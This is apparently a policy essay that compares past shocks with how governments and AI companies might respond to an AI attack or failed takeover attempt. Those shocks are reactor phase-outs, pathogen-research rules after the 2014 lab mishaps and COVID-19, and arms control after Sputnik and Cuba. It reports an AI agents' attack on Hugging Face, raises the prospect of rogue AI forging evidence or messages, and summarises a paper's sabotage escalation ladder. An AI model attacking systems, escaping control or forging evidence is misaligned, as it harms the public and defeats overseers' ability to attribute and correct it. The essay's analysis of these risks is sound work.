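Restraint lasted longest in countries that could manage without the reactors. Italy got only a small share of its electricity from them. Germany got roughly a fifth and had coal, gas, imports and a growing supply of wind and solar power. In Belgium, where reactors produced about half the electricity, the government kept postponing the closures. Sweden, which also depended heavily on its reactors, had planned to close them all by 2010, but most were still running that year.

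Organised opponents kept nuclear power a political issue after public fear faded. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and a Green Party that could enter government. Nuclear power's commercial rivals also contributed to the opposition. Makarin and colleagues examined votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014. Members voted against nuclear power more often when they received more money from fossil-fuel companies, but only after Chernobyl. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident. These groups had wanted to limit nuclear power for years, and the accident made their case more persuasive.

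Laws made nuclear phase-outs harder to reverse but could not make them permanent. Germany relaxed its first phase-out within ten years, and Belgium's law lasted 22 years. In Japan, utilities in practice need a governor's consent to restart a plant, which slowed the return to nuclear power. Demolition is harder to reverse than any of these measures. By the time German politicians were again debating nuclear power in 2025, the owners had begun dismantling the reactors. By contrast, a company that has withdrawn an AI model can restore it from a stored file.

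Finally, closing reactors did not give any country's military rivals an advantage. Germany could import electricity from France, and states with nuclear weapons could close their power stations and still keep the weapons. A government that paused AI development would take a greater military risk, because the models it gave up might also have been useful to its armed forces.

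## Pathogen research and pandemic planning after COVID-19

Investigators learned fairly quickly what had failed at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. COVID-19 killed far more people, but nobody has established how it began, so governments have had to decide what to change while still arguing about the cause. By contrast, several laboratory mishaps in the United States in 2014 killed nobody and had clear causes, and the government restricted some of the riskiest research within months.

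### The funding pause of 2014

In June 2014, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, treated anthrax bacteria to kill them and sent the samples to laboratories with fewer protections. Eight days later, bacteria grew on a test plate, so the samples might have contained live anthrax. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the agency's director, Frieden, told Congress that 81 staff had been advised to take antibiotics. None showed symptoms, and later experiments suggested that the bacteria in the samples had probably been dead.

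The main cause was that no senior scientist had approved a written plan for the experiment. Frieden closed the laboratory and stopped the agency's other high-security laboratories from sending out biological material until each had corrected its procedures. He had also just learned that CDC staff had accidentally contaminated a mild bird flu sample with H5N1, a far deadlier strain, and shipped it to another laboratory. CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review* describes a third case, in which old vials at another government laboratory turned out to contain live smallpox virus.

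In October, the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger ability. The pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. None of the mishaps had involved such an experiment, but scientists had been arguing about this research since 2011, when two teams studied how H5N1 might spread through the air. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) lists both the argument and the mishaps as causes of the pause. The mishaps gave critics, who already had a proposal, evidence that even the best laboratories make mistakes.

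The U.S. Government (2014) expected to agree on a new policy in less than a year, but doing so took more than three. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the funding pause stopped 21 projects, but 10 of them later received funding through exemptions.

In December 2017, a review system replaced the pause. Before paying for an experiment that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen, the health department would ask whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called this a small step forward but saw a loophole, because only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, did not think the new policy changed much.

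Officials seldom used the system. By January 2023 they had reviewed only three proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, and their advice was not binding. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the policy was unclear and had gaps. Its recommendations for fixing the system were still outstanding at the end of 2025. Agencies made more progress on ordinary safety reforms. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), they had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research from the previous decade.

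### Two explanations for COVID-19

Most scientists who study the question think the COVID-19 virus passed to people from animals. Many of the earliest known patients lived or worked near a market in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. Swabs from the market contained the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market.

The other hypothesis is a laboratory accident. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the same city, collected and altered bat coronaviruses, and China has not released records that might settle the question. But no public evidence shows that the institute had the pandemic virus, or one close enough to have given rise to it, before the outbreak.

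Official bodies disagree too. In January 2025 the CIA began to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence. Other US intelligence agencies had earlier leaned towards an animal origin, also with low confidence. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that most of the available evidence suggested an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without information that China had withheld.

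In December 2024, the Republican majority on a US House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory or research accident was the likely cause of the pandemic, while the Democratic minority thought that both an accident and a natural origin remained plausible.

The argument then turned to who had influenced the assessments. In June 2026, US director of national intelligence Tulsi Gabbard accused Anthony Fauci of steering intelligence agencies away from the laboratory hypothesis and lying to Congress about it (Gabbard, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, 2026). Fauci, who had led NIH's infectious-disease institute, had denied under oath that he took part in such discussions. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports that she released declassified documents to support her claims. Even if the documents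 proved that Fauci had influenced the agencies, they would not show where the virus came from.

Gabbard's office described the Wuhan research as "widely viewed" as the source of a laboratory leak. A year earlier, the trade publication Fierce Biotech had run the headline *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. Official bodies are split on the question, so neither "widely viewed" nor "unsupported" fits.

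### Why the dispute divided the response

People who disagree about the origin of COVID-19 could still agree on what to do. Suppose stricter laboratory rules cost $2 billion a year and would prevent $20 billion a year in expected losses if laboratories are a serious source of pandemics, but nothing otherwise. The rules are worth having if there is more than a 10% chance that laboratories are a serious source. If the figures for controls on the wildlife trade are the same, someone who puts the chance at 20% for one source and 80% for the other should support both measures. The origin of one pandemic is also limited evidence about the origin of the next. The laboratory mishaps of 2014 had already shown that laboratories needed better safety, and the SARS outbreak that began in 2002 had shown that the animal trade was dangerous.

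Who was to blame depended on the explanation. A laboratory accident would implicate Chinese officials, the institute's scientists and possibly the American agencies that had funded some of its work. An animal origin would implicate the officials who had allowed the wildlife trade to continue. People who supported laboratory reform could therefore seem to be alleging an accident, and those who opposed it could seem to be covering one up.

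One disputed experiment also shows how hard it is to write rules for this research. Researchers at the Wuhan institute used American money to put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1. These proteins help a virus enter cells. The altered virus could infect human cells, but so could the original. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people think the 2014 pause should have stopped the work, while others reply that the change had not made the virus more transmissible. NIH decided that the pause did not apply. Whether the experiment had anything to do with COVID-19 is a separate question, and NIH has said that the viruses involved were too distantly related to have become the pandemic virus.

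### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The Biden administration published a stricter review policy in May 2024. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), blamed the previous administration for weak oversight and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready.

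NIH began suspending projects in June 2025. The new policy was due within 120 days of the order but took 441. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist useful drugs and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes that would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life and might escape the body's defences.

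A single independent body will review borderline projects. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. Existing suspensions remain in place until both are ready.

These rules are much stricter on paper than the 2014 pause, which covered three groups of viruses and had no fixed penalties. They are also vague. The policy says dangerous research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote tells officials to weigh the possible medical benefits against the harm. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, as saying agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

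The suspensions give some support to the second worry. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that could help detect and treat disease.

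The critics' objections to the ban's wording are stronger than their objections to its aim. GAO found broad agreement that the riskiest experiments endanger the public, but no agreement on the extent to which they have led directly to vaccines or treatments. A narrower ban with a published list of examples might remove most of the danger without stopping tuberculosis research.

The policy also doesn't cover all privately funded research, because it works by attaching conditions to federal money. Covering the rest would require a new law. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

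### Preparing for the next pandemic

In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. It commits countries to better disease surveillance and fairer access to vaccines, but gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination.

Negotiators postponed the most difficult part of the agreement, whose details they were asked to settle in an annex by May 2026. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, drug companies that join the system would make 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as donations. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, so signing would have begun more than six years after the start of the pandemic even if everything had gone to plan. The agreement takes effect only after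 60 countries ratify it.

The United States will not be part of it. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump gave notice that the country would leave WHO, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19 among his reasons. The withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest donor and cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

Funding for preparedness rose during the COVID-19 emergency and then fell. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that less than 1% of international health aid, under $400 million, went to pandemic preparedness in 2019. In 2020, donors spent $13.7 billion on the health response to COVID-19. Total health aid, which pays for much more than pandemics, reached about $80 billion in 2021 and fell to about $39 billion in 2025.

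A new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank raised about $2 billion in its first phase. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021, but Congress never funded it in full.

Despite these figures, some things did improve. Regulators authorised COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years. The messenger RNA (mRNA) method behind two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines can be adapted quickly to a new virus. Researchers had worked on it for decades, but its use in the pandemic proved that it worked at scale, and pandemic funding paid for factories.

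Wastewater monitoring also became more common. It can detect infections in a town by testing its sewage, including infections among people who never see a doctor. The CDC set up a national system in 2020, and health officials have since used wastewater monitoring to look for measles and bird flu.

Governments can also give up these gains. In August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, and the White House proposed deep cuts to wastewater monitoring. Scientists keep what they have learned when a grant ends, but a surveillance network stops working without funding. Similarly, after a failed AI takeover attempt, engineers might have better tools for containing AI, while governments might cut their emergency budgets within a few years.

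### Finding the cause of an AI attack

The 2014 mishaps led to quick action that most officials could accept, partly because nobody disputed what had happened. The pandemic led to stricter rules, but only more than six years after it began. Those rules drew on a contested account of the cause, so a later administration has more reason to rewrite them. Two cases are too few to prove that agreement about what happened made the difference. The CDC was correcting its own laboratories and the funding pause affected only 21 projects, whereas reforms after a pandemic have to involve many governments and industries.

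Early attribution would be valuable after an AI attack because evidence disappears. Chinese officials closed and disinfected the Wuhan market before investigators could test the live mammals sold there. Deleting a rogue AI's copies could likewise destroy evidence, so governments would do well to agree beforehand which independent investigators would have access to the AI's logs and weights. Otherwise, the company or state most likely to be blamed might control the evidence, as China did.

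*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, also treats attribution as a form of deterrence. That makes sense for human attackers who fear punishment, but much less for an AI with nothing to lose.

Investigating an AI attack would in some ways be easier than investigating the origin of COVID-19. Computers keep far more detailed records of what happens on them than exist for a market or a forest, and OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July attack within a day of comparing notes. But an AI, unlike a virus, might forge evidence, so quickly blaming a rival state could be worse than taking longer to investigate. Governments could start with measures that make sense whoever was responsible, such as securing the controls of power stations, and wait for better evidence before retaliating.

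Funding would also give governments less control over AI than over pathogen research. The US government could pause virus experiments because it was paying for them, but private companies finance most of the development of leading AI models.

Identifying the cause is more urgent after an AI attack than it was with COVID-19. Vaccines worked regardless of where the virus had come from, but a hospital deciding whether to switch off its AI would need to know which model had attacked and whether its own was related.

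## Rival states after Sputnik and the Cuban missile crisis

After COVID-19, the argument over whether to blame China mainly slowed reform. A shock can do more harm when two states are already preparing for war with each other, because it can speed up their arms race, as the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik did in 1957. After the Cuban missile crisis five years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreements, but the Soviet Union also built missiles faster than ever.

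### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, was an 84-kilogram metal sphere with a radio transmitter. The satellite was harmless, but a rocket able to put it in orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union had tested such a missile in August 1957, and few Americans had paid attention. In December, the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on the launch pad.

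In the year after Sputnik's launch, the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (February 1958) to fund ambitious military research and opened NASA (October 1958). The National Defense Education Act provided about $1 billion over four years, much of it for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The National Science Foundation's annual budget rose from about $40 million to more than $130 million by 1959. The United States already had missile and satellite programmes before Sputnik, but the launch ended most of the resistance to paying for them.

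Fear also distorted the American response to Sputnik. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy promised to close this "missile gap" in his 1960 election campaign and began enlarging the American missile force soon after taking office. Satellite photographs then showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. Kennedy continued the build-up anyway, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

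The satellites that took those photographs came from a programme that President Eisenhower approved four months after Sputnik. Though a product of the arms race, they later made it possible to check agreements that limited it.

### Agreements and missiles after Cuba

In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Almost two weeks into the crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. During the negotiations, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters.

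In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct teletype link, the "hotline", which was working by the end of August. Further agreements followed over the next nine years.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The arsenals of five existing nuclear powers |
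| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | The missiles themselves |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | The number of missile launchers | The number of warheads on each missile |

Over the same period, the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. The Soviet figures below are Western estimates.

| | 1962 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | Fewer than 50 | About 1,500 |
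| US intercontinental missiles | About 200 | 1,054 |
| Soviet nuclear warheads, all types | About 3,300 | About 14,500 |
| US nuclear warheads, all types | About 25,500 | About 26,500 |

The agreements slowed some kinds of competition and redirected others. Both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. After SALT I, both put more warheads on each missile.

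### How much the crisis caused

Historians disagree about how far the crisis explains either the Soviet missile build-up or the treaties. The crisis probably strengthened a missile programme that would have gone ahead without it. Soviet leaders had approved the R-36, one of their main new missiles, in April 1962, before the crisis, and Kennedy's build-up had given them a reason to want it. They approved the UR-100, which they later deployed in the largest numbers, in March 1963. The missiles in Cuba had been a cheap way to make up for a shortage of long-range ones, and the shortage remained after Khrushchev removed them. The best-known evidence that the crisis influenced the build-up is a remark by the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov, who told an American negotiator soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again.

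The test ban also had earlier causes. Negotiations began in 1958, when fallout from tests was already frightening the public. The United States and Britain proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union rejected it. A year later it signed a very similar treaty. The crisis may have changed Khrushchev's mind, but by then he had also finished a large series of tests and was quarrelling openly with China. In *A Constructed Peace*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg connects the treaty to a wider European settlement that kept West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons.

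The case that the crisis led to later agreements is strongest for the hotline, which fixed a problem both leaders had just experienced, and weakest for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT, which came much later. China's first nuclear test, in 1964, gave both superpowers a new reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

### What made agreement possible

Both sides feared nuclear war and the spread of the bomb to more countries. They could also check compliance with their agreements. Instruments outside a country could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they left underground tests out of the test ban. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and the 1972 agreements prohibited interference with those satellites.

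Finally, neither side had to give up its ability to retaliate, so the Soviet build-up did not simply work against the later agreements. In January 1964, President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which was far behind, refused. By 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States and accepted a freeze on launchers.

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing.

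### How governments might respond to a failed takeover attempt

Governments would all see a failed takeover attempt as evidence of the same danger only if they all believed the AI had acted on its own. Photographs left little doubt about whose missiles were in Cuba. If an AI developed in California blacked out Shanghai, however, Chinese leaders might suspect an American weapon, and an American statement that the AI had escaped would sound much like a cover story. Some American officials might also wonder whether a Chinese agency had tampered with the model.

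A government might instead seize the technology. The United States did this with nuclear research in 1946, when Congress passed a law making it a state monopoly. The law also ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb and went on to build its own. Nationalizing AI companies could make it easier to impose safety rules, and would leave a president with fewer parties to represent in negotiations. It could also give control of the most capable models to people whose job is to stay ahead of a rival, and lead allies to start their own projects.

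Governments might also conclude that they need stronger AI for defence, particularly if their own AI tools had helped to defeat the attacker. The US government already reasons this way about cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Some company executives also cite China as a reason not to slow down.

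A simple model shows why the shock could push either way. Suppose two states have agreed to stop some dangerous kind of AI research. A state that cheats gains G if its rival does not notice and loses L if it does. Either way, it runs a risk r of losing control of its own AI, at a cost of D. If p is the chance of getting caught, cheating pays when

(1 − p)G − pL − rD > 0

Suppose, using invented figures, that a state gains 10 from cheating undetected (G), loses 5 if caught (L) and loses 100 if AI escapes its control (D). If leaders think the risk of losing control is 1%, inspectors need a more than 60% chance of catching cheats to deter them. If a failed takeover attempt convinces leaders that the risk is 5%, a chance of about 33% is enough. But the attempt would also show how powerful AI had become. If that doubled the perceived gain from cheating to 20, it would cancel the effect of the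 added fear, and inspectors would again need a 60% chance.

Limits on AI are also harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its computers are doing, and a model fits on a few disks. An agreement is therefore best suited to activities that need a lot of identifiable equipment, such as very large training runs, though better methods could reduce the equipment required.

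An agreement would also have to leave each state confident in its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that advanced AI might locate submarines or mobile missile launchers that are now hard to find. A state that stopped developing AI early could fear losing its ability to retaliate if its rival continued in secret. A ban on further development that let both sides keep their existing models would be closer to the agreements that worked than a demand for disarmament would be.

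### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They do not expect a voluntary halt to succeed. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger a halt, and that without verification each side would assume the other was continuing in secret.

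Hendrycks and colleagues think fear of sabotage could restrain states. If a rival races to build an AI far stronger than anyone else's, it may lose control of the AI, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone. Either outcome gives other states a reason to disable the project. If every state expects sabotage, all should be deterred from racing. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

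The paper describes a series of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers. It might then secretly degrade a training run, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them, then physical attacks on these sites, and finally threats against unrelated targets. Burying a large data centre for protection could make construction take three to five times as long, and the data centre would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

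Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this situation already exists but must be maintained, much as the ABM Treaty preserved mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack. They say states should explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine code on site and report only whether a project complied, so that no human learned its secrets.

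A failed takeover attempt would make the threat of sabotage more believable, because leaders would have seen how another country's loss of control could harm them. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in places. A nuclear strike is hard to mistake for anything else, but nobody has agreed on when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. A state might therefore attack too late, or attack a harmless project. Inspections would help, but inspectors who could identify dangerous projects could also verify a treaty. The threat of sabotage would then be one way to enforce an agreement rather than a substitute for one.

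Sabotage may also only delay a project. The paper compares it to Stuxnet, the malware thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Iran replaced them and continued. An AI developer with a copy of its model elsewhere might resume much sooner. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its projects, spread them across many sites and hurry, which would make it harder for its own staff to notice a misaligned model. A saboteur who corrupted a model's training might even create the danger the attack was meant to prevent.

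MAIM would also make a rogue AI's attack harder to recognise. Its escalation ladder includes attacks on data centres and power stations, so if an AI damaged them, the victim could easily mistake the attack for a rival's sabotage.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started to address this risk of misunderstanding. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover export controls on chips. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to the system at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements in which the two governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue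 on risks and benefits. The American statement calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Seven weeks after the governments announced the channel, he still described it as something they had agreed to establish. The 1963 hotline began operating ten weeks after its agreement was signed, but that agreement specified the equipment and the cable route. An AI channel would also need a way to prove that messages were genuine, since a rogue AI might forge them.

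Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Compliance would be difficult to check because an outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

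None of these announcements limits how capable AI may become or how fast companies may develop it. In Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump told the same summit that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he also promised to block regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. In September he had said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

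The United States is trying to widen its lead. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, with new licensing rules for operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making its own chips. The American government is objecting to limits even though it believes it is ahead, whereas in 1964 it was the weaker side that refused a freeze, because it would have stayed behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

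## The AI companies' slowdown pledges of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the same month that the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, the leaders of four rival AI companies said that AI should develop more slowly. They spoke less than two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so their pledges are an ongoing test of whether an attack that injured nobody can lead to restraint. By early December, some companies had delayed or cancelled work to their own disadvantage, but there was no sign that AI progress had slowed.

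### The letter of 28 July

The idea of a slowdown is older than the attack. In June, Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and builds its own successor. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the essay raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause. The attack made the proposal more urgent, much as the laboratory mishaps of 2014 helped scientists who already wanted limits on virus research.

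On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They did not call for a slowdown, and signing the statement did not commit them to one.

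The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Nearly a quarter of them withheld their names, according to the count in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list. Those who gave their names included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Within days the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

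OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Sam Altman sounded more shaken in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reports him saying that the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The dilemma in the headline is that every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the rest.

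### Amodei's essay

Pressure grew in early September. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) links the debate to the agent incidents and to a high-profile resignation, apparently that of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Members of Congress were asking the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no more misaligned but more capable, might take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also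 wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, since Anthropic and others had already experienced milder ones.

Amodei had opposed earlier calls for a pause because he saw no good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two of alignment work, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk.

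"Pacing", as he defines it, allows training to continue. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own staff. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
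- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to need government help because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan also limits how far democracies should slow down. If American companies gave up more than their lead over China, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would overtake them and endanger national security. This limit could rule out the extra year or two he hopes for. If Chinese developers were eight months behind, for example, American companies could slow down by only eight months in total before falling behind. A longer slowdown would require China's agreement or a larger lead. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which could enlarge the lead but also give China a reason to distrust an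 American proposal to slow down.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the endorsements came within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

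Altman's later remarks suggest that "pacing" might require so little that almost any company that spends money on safety is doing it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quotes him as saying that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs.

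### Objections to the plan

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News describes him as more optimistic about AI's future and reports that some technology leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to make rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

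The argument about China is a good objection to a long slowdown by American companies alone, but Amodei had already conceded it. It is a weaker objection to a short slowdown, since a lead is useful partly because it gives whoever has it time to be careful.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is suspicious for a different reason: Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. He agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. A rule that slows every company can help the leader stay ahead. Three of Anthropic's rivals also endorsed the plan, which makes it less likely that the plan would help only Anthropic, but all four companies might benefit from rules that newcomers could not afford to follow.

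In November, Amodei published a more detailed proposal that answers part of this charge. He wrote that a federal law should be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Companies trying to capture their regulator usually want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, which is otherwise critical.

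### The antitrust suit

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and an agreement to delay better products could be one. Good motives may not be a defence: in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, even though the society argued that the ban protected public safety. A company can slow down on its own, or obey a law that slows everyone, without this risk, but the second step of Amodei's plan may involve companies promising each other to slow down.

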